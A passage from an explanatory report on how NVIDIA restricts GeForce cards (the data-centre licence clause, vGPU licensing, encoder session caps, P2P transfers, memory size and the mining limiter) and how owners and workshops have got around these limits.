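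AMD was the obvious alternative for a company that objected to the new terms, but few AI developers could switch easily because they had written their programs for CUDA. DatacenterDynamics described AMD's software as less successful. In the summer of 2017, AMD agreed to work with the Chinese internet company Baidu on software for AMD's data-centre GPUs, but a month later Baidu announced it would deploy Nvidia's V100s.

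NVIDIA also tried to reassure academics. It said researchers often adapted GeForce and Titan cards for non-commercial work, or for other research below data-centre scale, and that it did not intend to prohibit this. But it gave this assurance to journalists and did not add it to the licence. It also did not make clear whether a university could run a large cluster of GeForce cards.

### The Sakura Internet case

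In April 2017, Sakura Internet began to charge by the hour for the servers with Titan X cards that it already rented out for deep learning. Prices started at 267 yen (roughly $2.50) for a model with several of the older, Maxwell-generation cards. The company's *さくらインターネット、「高火力コンピューティング」を時間課金で提供開始* (2017) presented this as a way to open deep learning to students, researchers and start-ups. Customers of its wider high-performance computing service included an insurance company and the developers of Ponanza, a program that plays shogi (Japanese chess).

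Sakura also offered Tesla cards, but they were worse value for this work. A commenter on TechPowerUp estimated from Sakura's price list that, for programs that need only FP32, the newer Titan X servers were about four times as cost-effective as the best Tesla option.

In late 2017, NVIDIA sent Sakura a written notice. According to the customer notice that Sakura published on 21 December, NVIDIA said that downloading the GeForce driver to these servers under the new terms infringed its copyright, specifically its right to control copying. NVIDIA also seems to have asked Sakura to stop providing the servers to customers who had downloaded the driver on or after 7 December, but the English version that circulated is a machine translation and is garbled at this point.

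Sakura did not concede that NVIDIA was right, and said it was examining the claim with experts. But 21 days after the licence changed, it temporarily stopped accepting new orders for both of its Titan X models because a dispute might inconvenience customers. It continued to offer servers with the Tesla P40, P100 and V100.

Neither company appears to have said publicly how the matter ended. Sakura Internet's *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (2025) lists the V100 as the standard card in the same line of servers as of April 2025. The company's *GPU Bare Metal Server* describes its more recent AI servers, which have eight B200 chips each. The V100 and B200 are both data-centre products.

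Other hosting companies had the same problem. A participant in *Nvidia's change of licensing terms* reported that OVH, a large French provider, was studying the question. The Ubuntu user who filed the bug report was renting a server with a GTX 1080 from the German company Hetzner and asked whether to shut it down.

### Whether a court would enforce it

No court appears to have ruled on the clause, and NVIDIA does not appear to have sued anyone over it. It is hard to tell from this how often NVIDIA has used the clause. The company told The Register that it contacted users who broke the terms and tried to resolve each case individually, and it asked anyone with doubts to call its sales department. Disputes that go further may also stay private, because the licence containing the 2017 wording sends most of them to arbitration, although NVIDIA can still ask a court for an injunction. NVIDIA had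 switched to ordinary courts in California by February 2023, but returned to arbitration in its February 2025 licence.

In the United States, NVIDIA has a plausible case. The most relevant precedent is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), about players who broke an online game's terms by using software that played for them. The federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits the permission itself, rather than adding a separate promise, and the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. NVIDIA's phrase "is not licensed for" fits the first condition well. NVIDIA can argue that installing a driver meets the second, while a data centre could reply that a computer's location has nothing to do with copying. If the data centre won that argument, NVIDIA could still sue for breach of contract,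 but it would have to prove its losses.

Users have somewhat stronger grounds for challenging the ban under European and Japanese law. The EU's software directive lets someone who has lawfully acquired a program make the copies needed for its intended use, but a contract can restrict this. A German court could also strike down an unfair standard term, even in a contract between businesses. In Japan, the owner of a copy of a program may make the copies needed to run it. NVIDIA would answer that its customers only license the driver and don't own it.

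Many customers were angriest that NVIDIA had changed the terms after they had bought their cards. The change did not alter the sale itself, and the post on Lambda's forum concluded that the clause did not apply to drivers released before 30 November 2017. Its author had talked to lawyers but warned that the post was not legal advice. NVIDIA's website showed the Ubuntu user the new terms even for an older driver, which suggested a stricter reading, but the licence file in Ubuntu's own copy did not contain the clause.

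A commenter on Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters* suggested keeping an old driver, because most updates only improved games. This worked for cards people already had, but each new generation of cards needs a new driver. A data centre could therefore avoid the clause this way only until it upgraded its hardware.

### The current licence and the open-source driver

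The ban is still in the 25 February 2025 version of NVIDIA's driver licence. Customers may use GeForce and Titan software only with cards they own, and the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The licence still does not define a data centre or make an exception for research. NVIDIA had removed the exception for blockchain processing by the version of 27 February 2023, which came a few months after Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency mined with GPUs, stopped using miners.

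The newer text gives NVIDIA more ways to enforce its terms. Customers must provide information that NVIDIA reasonably requests to check their compliance, and NVIDIA does not lose its right to enforce a term by failing to act. The permission is also now explicitly "revocable". But both sides must sign any change to the agreement, which would help a customer argue that later terms did not apply to a driver they already had.

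Driver packages from Linux distributions that include NVIDIA's current terms now contain the clause. The copy of the terms in Calculate Linux, for example, has the same ban as the one on NVIDIA's website.

In 2022, NVIDIA began to publish the kernel modules of its Linux driver, which connect the operating system to the GPU, as open source. This might seem to offer a way around the licence, although the modules are only part of the driver. The Linux distribution Debian includes the texts of two open-source licences, GPL-2 and Expat (also known as MIT), in its licence file for the driver, and both allow use for any purpose, including in a data centre.

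But the kernel modules can't run a CUDA program without NVIDIA's firmware and CUDA libraries, which NVIDIA supplies only as binaries under its own terms. A data centre that uses the open modules with a GeForce card therefore still depends on software that the ban covers. Someone could avoid the ban by writing replacements for the CUDA libraries, but that would take far more work than most companies could justify to save money on graphics cards.

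### Large companies complied and small ones often didn't

The clause seems to have worked well against large companies. Sakura stopped taking orders within three weeks, before any court had considered NVIDIA's claim. It needed NVIDIA's cooperation to keep offering Tesla cards. The biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out NVIDIA's data-centre chips but not GeForce cards, which other companies rent out. Cloud providers also have separate contracts with NVIDIA. The German provider STACKIT publishes a cloud driver licence from NVIDIA (2024). A provider with such contracts has a lot to lose by breaking the GeForce terms, and NVIDIA can easily see what it offers.

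It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour the clause caused, because large companies also had technical reasons to choose data-centre cards, including more memory, error correction and faster connections between GPUs. Sakura is the one well-documented case of a company that was already selling access to the cheaper cards and stopped after hearing from NVIDIA.

Small companies have rented out GeForce cards openly for years. StarryDNS's *Powerful GPU Servers* advertises a server in Osaka with two RTX 3060 cards for $329 a month, and others in France with older GeForce cards. The RTX 3060 came out in 2021, so StarryDNS can't be relying on a driver from before the ban. Vast.ai and RunPod, two services that rent out GPUs by the hour, have offered the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, the top gaming cards of their generations. None of these companies had to modify the cards or defeat any protection, and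 their customers get the cards' full performance.

NVIDIA knows about the practice. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on its developer forum, the founder of a start-up asked whether they could rent out GeForce cards, and pointed out that LeaderGPU already did so while belonging to Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. Someone who appeared to be an employee replied that NVIDIA did not allow GeForce cards in data centres except for blockchain, but did not explain LeaderGPU's position. LeaderGPU may have had a private agreement, or NVIDIA may have chosen not to act.

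Tolerating small operators makes commercial sense for NVIDIA. Many of their customers could not afford data-centre chips, so shutting the operators down would reduce NVIDIA's card sales and gain it little. If an operator grew large enough to take customers from NVIDIA's data-centre business, NVIDIA could still send it a letter like the one it sent Sakura.

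## Licensed GPU sharing between virtual machines

Many companies run their employees' desktops as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. NVIDIA's vGPU software divides a GPU among them, so each machine gets a fixed part of the memory and takes turns on the processors. A card with 48 GB of memory can serve 24 virtual machines with 2 GB each.

NVIDIA left its ban on GeForce cards in data centres to the contract, but it uses software to restrict vGPU. It imposes two separate limits:

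- **The device ID.** The host driver, which runs on the server itself, offers vGPU only if the GPU's device ID belongs to a supported product. NVIDIA lists more than 25 data-centre and professional cards, and no GeForce card.
- **The licence.** The driver inside each virtual machine must obtain a licence from a licence server, even on a supported card.

Someone who wants to share a GeForce card for free has to get past both.

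### Prices and penalties

NVIDIA charges for the software per concurrent user. Its suggested prices are $10 a year for streaming single applications, $50 for an office desktop and $250 for a workstation that runs professional graphics or AI programs. A server with 24 concurrent users costs $1,200 a year in office licences or $6,000 in workstation licences. Schools and universities pay $50 for the workstation licence.

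These licences are also a form of feature segmentation, because the same GPU can do less under a cheaper licence. For example, only the workstation licence includes CUDA.

A virtual machine without a licence keeps working for a while and then slows down, much as an AI chip might under offline licensing. The desktop figures come from NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16 of the software, and the AI figures come from NVIDIA's *Licensing*.

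| Time since the machine started | Desktops and workstations | AI and other computing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second; CUDA programs slow down | Idle-level performance |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second; CUDA stops and some programs fail | Idle-level performance |

The 2026 edition of NVIDIA's guide keeps the two stages for desktops but no longer gives the exact caps. An AI machine returns to full speed as soon as it gets a licence. If a licensed AI machine loses contact with the licence server, it slows down after seven days by default. Customers who run their own licence server can change this period.

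NVIDIA doesn't enforce every licence this way. When a customer gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine for ordinary PC applications, the contract requires a licence but the software doesn't enforce it, and NVIDIA's status tool reports the product as licensed regardless. When several people share an application server, the software checks for one person's licence, and only the contract requires licences for the others. NVIDIA seems to expect most companies to pay without being forced to.

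### A soldering iron in 2013

GPU owners were changing device IDs years before anyone unlocked vGPU on GeForce cards. In 2013, gnif, a member of the electronics forum EEVblog, wanted to use a GTX 690 with several monitors under Linux. NVIDIA supported this on GeForce cards under Windows, but Linux users needed a professional Quadro card. According to Softpedia's *What NVIDIA Doesn't Want You to Know*, the Quadro K5000 cost almost $1,000 more than the GTX 690, although it had one GPU instead of two and ran 25 to 30 percent slower.

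gnif changed two tiny components on the circuit board, and the computer then recognised one of the card's two GPUs as a K5000. Tom's Hardware's *Tweaker Turns GeForce GTX 690 Into a Quadro K5000* noted that the professional and consumer cards were almost identical apart from their memory.

Other owners used the method for virtual machines. In April 2013, a participant in the forum thread *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts* (2013) reported turning a GTX 680 into a GRID K2, which NVIDIA sold for virtual desktops. The card worked "perfectly" with VMware's desktop software, but the owner wanted more memory, which a new device ID could not provide. The post doesn't mention vGPU, which was only one of the ways VMware's software could use a GPU.

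The thread has almost two million views. Far fewer people have probably made the change, because it took some soldering skill and a mistake could ruin an expensive card.

### vgpu_unlock

In January 2021, Jonathan Johansson, a programmer also known as DualCoder, started a project to enable vGPU on some GeForce cards without soldering. The project's description, *vgpu_unlock* (2021), pointed out that these cards had the same physical chip as a supported Tesla card, so the lack of vGPU was "only a software limitation".

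The tool gave NVIDIA's host software the device ID of a supported card with the same chip. The GTX 1080 Ti, for example, uses the same chip design as the Tesla P40, so the host software could treat it as a P40 and divide it in the same way. NVIDIA's signed firmware didn't prevent this, because the tool changed nothing on the card. The check ran on the owner's computer, where the owner could alter any program.

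Johansson's method covered most of the GeForce cards that NVIDIA launched in the six years before its Ampere generation. When the project began, the newest of these cards (Turing) had been on sale for a little over two years and the oldest (Maxwell) for almost seven. The limit therefore lasted far longer than the one on the HD 6950, which lasted eleven days. This is weak evidence of how hard it was to defeat, since few owners of gaming cards want to run several virtual machines.

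The unlocked cards did not always work as well as the professional ones. Shah (2021) reported in *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* that many programs using OpenGL, a common graphics standard, were unstable on workstation-type virtual GPUs with recent drivers. One remedy gave good graphics performance but disabled CUDA. The tool also required a Linux server with KVM, Linux's built-in virtualisation software. It did not work with VMware, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* judged it useless for most users.

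Users still needed a licence after changing the device ID. Shah advised people to apply for NVIDIA's free 90-day trial, which NVIDIA still offered in 2025 for up to 128 users, according to its *vGPU FAQ*. According to a later community guide, *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*, owners found several ways around the licence check. This check also relied on software in a machine that the owner controlled.

Owners needed a new patch for each version of NVIDIA's host driver, which created regular work for volunteers but did not end the method. The delay could be short. A volunteer published a patch for version 15.0 two days after NVIDIA released it, along with the guide *NVIDIA vGPU with the GRID 15.0 driver*.

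### Why it stopped at Ampere

On NVIDIA cards older than the Ampere generation of 2020, the vGPU host driver created the virtual GPUs in software. Ampere and later cards use SR-IOV (single-root input/output virtualisation), a standard that lets one physical device appear to the server as many separate ones, called virtual functions. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* explains that the driver builds each virtual GPU on one of these functions. When Proxmox, a company that makes virtualisation software, turned on SR-IOV on a professional RTX A5000, the server listed 24 virtual functions as well as the card itself.

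GeForce cards don't offer these functions. NVIDIA stated in a 2021 FAQ that "SR-IOV is not supported on GeForce" (reproduced in AleksandarK, *NVIDIA Enables GPU Passthrough for Virtual Machines on Consumer-Grade GeForce GPUs*).

| Generation | How vGPU divides the card | GeForce cards that owners have unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell (2014) | In software | Most, but not the GTX 970 |
| Pascal (2016) | In software | All |
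| Turing (2018) | In software | All |
| Ampere (2020) | SR-IOV | None known |
| Ada (2022) | SR-IOV | None known |
| Blackwell (2025) | SR-IOV | None known |

The project's wiki stated in December 2021 that Ampere did not work, although Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck's *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* had listed GA102, the Ampere chip in the RTX 3090, as supported that April. Contributors had given a virtual machine (VM) a share of an RTX 3090, but the VM crashed as soon as its graphics driver started. They seem to have got past the device ID check and then failed because the card lacked something the driver needed.

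The RTX 3090 probably has the circuits for SR-IOV, because it uses the same chip design as the RTX A5000. If so, NVIDIA must have disabled them, and Shah thought it had most likely done so in the card's firmware. A participant in *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?*, a discussion among Linux users, recalled that NVIDIA had physically fused off the feature on cards after the RTX 20 series, but gave no source. Someone asked in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, whether the hardware or the firmware was responsible, but nobody answered that question.

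There is some indirect evidence for fuses. Since August 2023, tools have let owners load another card's signed firmware onto newer GeForce cards. If firmware alone disabled SR-IOV, a professional card's firmware might have restored it, but nobody appears to have reported that it did. The evidence isn't strong, because firmware made for a different circuit board can fail for many other reasons.

SR-IOV is therefore the most likely reason the method stopped working, but NVIDIA probably didn't adopt it to block the method. NVIDIA launched Ampere before Johansson's project existed, and Shah notes that SR-IOV also improved performance. As with the FP64 units that NVIDIA left out of its gaming chips, an engineering decision produced a stronger limit than the earlier software check.

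The method still did not work on newer cards in 2025. That year PolloLoco, who maintains the best-known community guide, updated it for version 19.0 of NVIDIA's software and warned that RTX 30 and RTX 40 cards would not work. Turing cards still worked, while Pascal and older cards had needed additional patches since version 17.0. The Linux users' discussion offered no working method for RTX 50 cards either.

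Professional branding doesn't guarantee vGPU support either. In *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, the owner of a laptop with an RTX A5000 tried to switch the GPU to the mode that vGPU needs, but NVIDIA's configuration tool reported that the device did not support it.

By November 2026, NVIDIA had reached version 21.1. Even if volunteers keep producing patches, the newest GeForce cards they can unlock are from an eight-year-old generation. Owners of newer cards can use a second-hand Turing card or a supported professional card instead. Shah also mentions sharing technologies from Intel and AMD, but Intel's ran only on slow integrated graphics and AMD's only on a few professional cards.

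### The block on GeForce cards in virtual machines

Until 2021, NVIDIA also restricted a much simpler arrangement, called passthrough, in which one virtual machine gets a whole GPU to itself. It is popular with Linux users who want to play Windows games. They keep one GPU for Linux and give the other to a virtual machine that runs Windows.

NVIDIA officially supported passthrough on Quadro cards but not on GeForce. If the GeForce driver detected that it was running in a virtual machine, it would not start the card, and Windows displayed "error code 43". StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* pointed out that the chips had always been capable of passthrough.

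Owners got past this block by changing the settings of their virtualisation software to hide the virtual machine from the driver. This gave them the full function without soldering or an altered driver. The block was easy to bypass because a program inside a virtual machine gets most of its information about the computer from the virtualisation software, which the owner controls.

NVIDIA removed the block with driver 465.89, released on 30 March 2021. *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine* (Kővágó, 2021), published the next day, described deleting the settings that had hidden the virtual machine and finding that a GTX 980 still worked. The card also worked under Windows 8.1, although NVIDIA had announced support only for Windows 10. When someone on the same mailing list asked what was new, Kozicki replied that there was now a commitment from NVIDIA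 and no more need to hide the virtual machine.

NVIDIA said the change would help Linux users who wanted to play Windows games and developers who tested games on both systems, but it did not explain why it had blocked them before. The most likely reason for the change is that the block no longer protected much revenue. Anyone who could set up passthrough could also follow the instructions for hiding the virtual machine, so the block mostly annoyed customers, some of whom bought from AMD instead. In *No more code error 43?*, a user of the security-focused operating system Qubes was still using an old, faulty AMD card for passthrough and planned to replace it with an NVIDIA card if the new driver worked.

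NVIDIA also gave up little by removing the block. It still allowed only one virtual machine per GeForce card, so a company that wanted to share a GPU among employees needed vGPU. The ban on GeForce cards in data centres remained. NVIDIA dropped the block two months after Johansson started vgpu_unlock, but there is no evidence the two were connected.

The person who replied in the thread on NVIDIA's developer forum did not expect vGPU itself to ever come to consumer cards, citing the work of developing and maintaining it.

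### Hobbyists and companies

Hobbyists seem to have been the main users of all these methods. Shah suggested using vgpu_unlock to host a gaming machine for friends or to run Windows programs on a Linux computer, and told readers not to use it in "any production environment". The guides direct people with problems to volunteers on Discord, a chat service.

Tom's Hardware suggested that people with hundreds or thousands of gaming cards might use the tool to sell remote desktops, but doubted the service would be good. No company appears to have admitted selling remote desktops this way. Some small operators may have done so, since an operator that broke NVIDIA's terms would have had good reason to keep quiet.

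Larger companies had much less to gain from vgpu_unlock. Their vGPU subscription includes support and updates, and the makers of professional software test their programs on the cards NVIDIA recommends. With vgpu_unlock, a company's desktops would have stopped working after every driver update until a volunteer fixed the tool. The company would have saved $5,000 a year on licences for 100 office desktops, or $25,000 for 100 workstations, plus the higher price of professional cards. The saving on licences is less than most companies would pay an engineer to maintain an unsupported system.

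Companies also face legal risks that hobbyists can mostly ignore. NVIDIA requires them to track how many people use vGPU and to hold enough licences. An audit could expose a company that had avoided paying, and a large company would struggle to hide dozens of unlicensed desktops from its own staff or an auditor.

There is no good evidence of how many sales NVIDIA lost. It has published no estimate, and the number of people who read a forum thread or download a tool is weak evidence of what they would otherwise have bought. Someone who divides an old gaming card among three virtual machines at home would probably not have paid thousands of dollars for a Tesla and another $750 a year for workstation licences. The losses were probably small, which would fit with NVIDIA's decisions to enforce some licences only by contract and to keep offering free trials that the unlockers openly recommended.

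## Encoder sessions, direct transfers and memory size on GeForce cards

Nobody is known to have unlocked vGPU on a GeForce card newer than the Turing generation, but people have removed three smaller limits even from recent models. NVIDIA restricts how many videos a computer with GeForce cards can encode at once, whether the cards can exchange data directly, and how much memory each card has. Owners removed the first two limits by altering software, and workshops get past the third by rebuilding the card.

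### The cap on video encoding

Since the Kepler generation of 2012, most NVIDIA GPUs have included NVENC, a separate block of circuits that compresses video and leaves the graphics cores free. Gamers use it to stream and record their games, and people with home media servers use it to convert films for several viewers at once. Each video being encoded uses one session, and NVIDIA caps the number of sessions on GeForce cards.

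The cap applies to the whole computer, so adding GeForce cards doesn't raise it. In *Session count limitation for NVENC (No Maxwell GPUs with 2+ NEVENC sessions?)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone with two GTX 690 cards (four GPUs in total) could encode only two videos at once. Another participant ran 25 sessions on one professional Quadro K4200, although each video ran at less than 10 frames per second.

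NVIDIA has raised the cap four times:

| Period | Sessions per computer |
|---|---|
| Until 2020 | 2 |
| 2020 to March 2023 | 3 |
| March 2023 to early 2024 | 5 |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | 8 |
| Since late 2025 | 12 |

NVIDIA's *NVENC Application Note* (July 2020) lists the cap of three, and the 2023, 2024 and current editions list the later caps. NVIDIA did little to publicise the changes. Kayo33 (2025), in *Number of NVENC sessions*, spotted the latest one on NVIDIA's website. The company behind vMix, a live video production program, then ran 12 encodes on an RTX 5070 with driver 591.44 but found no mention of the change in the release notes (vMix, *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes*).

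The driver enforces the session limit. At first, NVIDIA seems to have used licence keys. A participant in the forum thread recalled that a special key had allowed more than two sessions on a GTX 750 Ti, and that later drivers dropped the key but set a fixed number of sessions. A 2018 reply in *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC* (Veeramachaneni, 2018) claimed that the limit was in the firmware. This is probably wrong, because the patch the reply recommended changes only the driver.

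That patch may date from 2016. Ecosyste.ms' *nvidia-patch*, a catalogue entry for one public copy, lists July 2016 as the project's start date, four years after the first cards with NVENC. The first working version could be somewhat older or newer.

Each new driver undoes the patch, so volunteers have to adapt it and users have to apply it again. By early 2025, the main project had received almost 900 requests and contributions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*, and the volunteer who had supplied most of the recent Linux updates was asking for someone to take over. Ordinary users don't need much skill, because TechPowerUp offers the patch as an option in NVCleanstall, its tool for installing NVIDIA drivers (TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC*).

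NVIDIA does not appear to have tried to block the patch, and it has not explained why it raised the cap. Techgage, a hardware site, noted after the first increase that another would cut into sales of cheap Quadro cards. By 2023, the cap may have been driving away enough customers to outweigh its benefit to NVIDIA. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* pointed out that Intel's cheaper cards had no such limit.

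The cap now matters much less. The RTX 4090 has two active encoders. According to NVIDIA's speed figures, together they can compress about 47 high-definition videos at once at 30 frames per second on a fast setting, but only 12 on the slowest, highest-quality setting. A user who wants the best quality therefore gains nothing from the patch. The chip also has a third encoder, which NVIDIA activates only on the professional RTX 6000 Ada. The patch changes only the number of sessions allowed, so it doesn't activate the third encoder on the RTX 4090.

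### Direct transfers between GPUs

An AI model that is too large for one GPU has to be split across several. In a common method called tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer and calculates part of each layer's result. The GPUs then have to combine their partial results before starting the next layer. They repeat this process for every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates, so communication delays add up.

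Peer-to-peer transfer (P2P) lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its cards. Without it, the data has to go through the computer's main memory. The RTX 4090 has no NVLink connector, so PCIe is its only direct route to another GPU. NVIDIA also restricted communication between GPUs on the A800 and H800, by reducing their NVLink bandwidth.

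When the RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, its driver wrongly reported that P2P was available, and NVIDIA's test programs failed. Owners complained on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*. NVIDIA replied that the card did not support P2P and that future drivers would report this correctly. A user who quoted the reply in *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*, a discussion among users of the AI software PyTorch, called it a "bummer" for people who had bought several of the cards for machine learning.

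The limit was in the Linux driver's open-source kernel modules. NVIDIA published these in May 2022 and confirmed that anyone may change and redistribute them. The developers of tinygrad, an open-source AI framework, produced a version that turned P2P on. It was public by 14 April 2024, when sheepymeh (2024) reported in *Low performance when running over NVLink* that it seemed to work well on RTX 3090 cards too. The limit had lasted about 18 months on the RTX 4090.

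Owners could leave NVIDIA's closed CUDA libraries and signed firmware unmodified, but some programs needed a further change. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) describes having to disable a check in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, because the check relied on one of the closed libraries, which still reported that the card did not support P2P. The setup also weakened a security protection that isolates devices from one another.

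P2P helps by avoiding the detour through main memory, and the benefit depends on how much a program's GPUs communicate with each other. The RTX 4090's PCIe connection carries at most about 32 GB per second in each direction, with or without P2P.

Two tests with vLLM gave very different results:

- **Two RTX 3090 cards.** The author of the 2026 post reported a gain of 10 to 30 percent. But the table in the same post lists 90 to 197 tokens per second with the changes and about 35 to 65 without them, which is a much larger gain. The author had also tuned another part of vLLM at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from P2P.
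- **Two RTX 5090 cards.** *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post on vLLM's forum, describes a better-controlled test that was meant to change only whether the cards used P2P. The average gain was 2.7 percent. The author measured each configuration only once, so a difference this small could be chance.

The true benefit for two cards that generate text may therefore be small. It should be larger for computers with more cards and for training, in which GPUs regularly exchange corrections to the whole model.

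NVIDIA kept the P2P limit on the RTX 5090, and owners removed it in the same way. By February 2026, a community version of the modules, updated for driver 590.48.01, supported the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. NVIDIA could probably make P2P much harder to restore by moving the check into signed firmware, but it had not done so by then.

### RTX 4090 cards with 48 GB of memory

Memory size determines which AI models a card can run. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone of a 12-billion-parameter model fill the RTX 4090's 24 GB. NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Ada uses the same chip design and has 48 GB, but it cost about $7,000, while the RTX 4090 launched at $1,599.

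Software cannot unlock extra memory because the chips are not on the card. The RTX 4090's circuit board has space for twelve 2 GB memory chips, and a 48 GB card needs 24. Workshops therefore move the GPU to a new board with space for chips on both sides. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes one such board, which closely resembled that of the older RTX 3090, which has 24 memory positions.

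A technician known as VIK-on demonstrated the conversion with a $142 kit, according to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*. The kit consisted of a cooler suited to servers with several cards and a board with most of the small components already in place. VIK-on moved the GPU and its twelve memory chips from an ordinary RTX 4090 to the new board, then added twelve more from broken graphics cards. The work required specialised soldering skills and expensive tools.

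The card also needs firmware that supports the extra memory. The BIOS sets up the memory chips when the card starts, and the ordinary RTX 4090 BIOS is configured for only 24 GB. A workshop can't just edit this BIOS, because the card checks its signature. VIK-on used leaked, modified firmware. It is unclear how this firmware passes the check, but NVIDIA or a card maker may have signed it for a design that never went on sale.

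Converted cards were available in China by June 2024, about 20 months after the RTX 4090's launch, according to Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super*. The RTX 4090D is a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market. Prices have varied widely:

| Converted card | Price in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D, 48 GB | About $2,500 | TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* |
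| RTX 4090, 48 GB, liquid-cooled | $3,400 | TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* |
| RTX 4090D, 48 GB, from data centres with spare capacity | $2,735–5,470 | 3DTested's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* |

Nobody appears to have published a count of these cards, but the business has grown beyond hobbyists. The Chinese cloud company AutoDL was renting out converted cards early on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2x VRAM for AI workloads*. By March 2025, sellers were listing them on online marketplaces (Law, 2025). In a later report on 32 GB RTX 4080 cards, TweakTown judged that the business was still growing and that the cards looked less like the work of individual repair shops.

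There don't seem to be any public figures on how often converted cards fail. The conversion exposes the GPU and its memory to the heat of soldering, and some of the added chips may come from faulty cards. Buyers also can't count on NVIDIA's warranty. Cloud companies rent out converted cards and would probably stop if the cards failed constantly, but this is only weak evidence of reliability, because a company that pays a third of the price of a professional card can afford to replace quite a few.

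A converted card mainly helps with models that would not otherwise fit in memory. The added memory doesn't make the GPU faster, because the connection between the chip and its memory stays the same width.

NVIDIA has not visibly responded to the conversions. A converted RTX 4090 still has more memory than the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's newer gaming flagship, which came out in 2025 with 32 GB.

### Free copies and soldering jobs

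The three methods differ most in the cost of applying them to one more card:

| | Encoder cap | P2P | 48 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit sits | Driver | Open-source part of the driver | Circuit board and signed firmware |
| Time until defeat | About four years | About 18 months | About 20 months |
| Cost of one more card | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $142 kit, 12 memory chips and skilled labour |
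| Work after a driver update | New patch | New version of the modules | None known |

The times say little about how strong the limits were: the encoder cap lasted longest and was probably the easiest to remove.

Once someone has written a software patch, a company can apply it to 1,000 cards almost as cheaply as a hobbyist can apply it to one. But to convert 1,000 cards to 48 GB, the company would need $142,000 worth of kits, 12,000 extra memory chips and 1,000 successful soldering jobs. Practice and better equipment reduce the cost of each job but don't eliminate it.

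That cost did not stop the trade, because the price gap was much larger. A buyer who chose a $2,500 converted card over a $7,000 RTX 6000 Ada saved $4,500 but gave up some speed, the warranty and official support. The encoder patch saves most users far less, but it spread because it was free. The need for physical work therefore deters people with little to gain, but when the price gap is large enough, workshops can profit by doing the work for buyers.

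## The cryptocurrency mining limiter of 2021 and 2022

In February 2021, NVIDIA began to limit cryptocurrency mining on its new gaming cards. The limiter, which NVIDIA soon named Lite Hash Rate (LHR), roughly halved the speed at which the cards could mine Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency, but left games at full speed. Miners had a stronger motive to defeat it than most of the hobbyists who unlocked vGPU or the video encoder, because even a partial bypass immediately increased the money their cards earned each day.

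### What mining demands of a GPU

Ethereum miners competed to add the next block of transactions to a shared record. A miner's computer combined the block's data with a trial number and ran them through a fixed calculation, called a hash, whose output looks random. If the output was low enough, the miner earned newly created currency. If not, the computer tried another number. GPUs suit this work because they can try many numbers at the same time. Miners measure speed, or hash rate, in millions of attempts per second, called megahashes per second (MH/s).

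The Ethereum network made mining harder whenever miners added computing power, so a new block still appeared about every 13 seconds (*Ethereum Emissions*, 2021). A miner's income therefore depended on their share of the network's total hash rate, and a card running at half speed earned half as much.

Bitcoin miners had largely moved from GPUs to chips built only for mining. Ethereum's hash, Ethash, was much less suited to such chips. According to Ducklin, in *Nvidia announces official “anti-cryptomining” software drivers*, Ethash takes its inputs from scattered places in a dataset that fills gigabytes of memory. Each hash requires 64 reads of 128 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 gigabytes per second, enough for about 44 million hashes per second. Owners measured 45 to 50 million without the limiter, some of them probably with overclocked memory. Ethereum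 mining speed thus depends mainly on memory speed, and gaming cards have very fast memory.

### Why NVIDIA wanted miners to buy something else

In early 2021, gamers could hardly find a new graphics card at its list price because chips were scarce and record cryptocurrency prices had revived mining. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reports that an RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors.

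NVIDIA presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers. Its announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), came a week before the launch of the RTX 3060, which had a list price of $329. A miner running the card at full speed could make a profit of about $5 a day and recover the purchase price in a little over two months. Halving the speed would make this take at least twice as long, which made the card less attractive, but a miner who expected prices to stay high could still make money.

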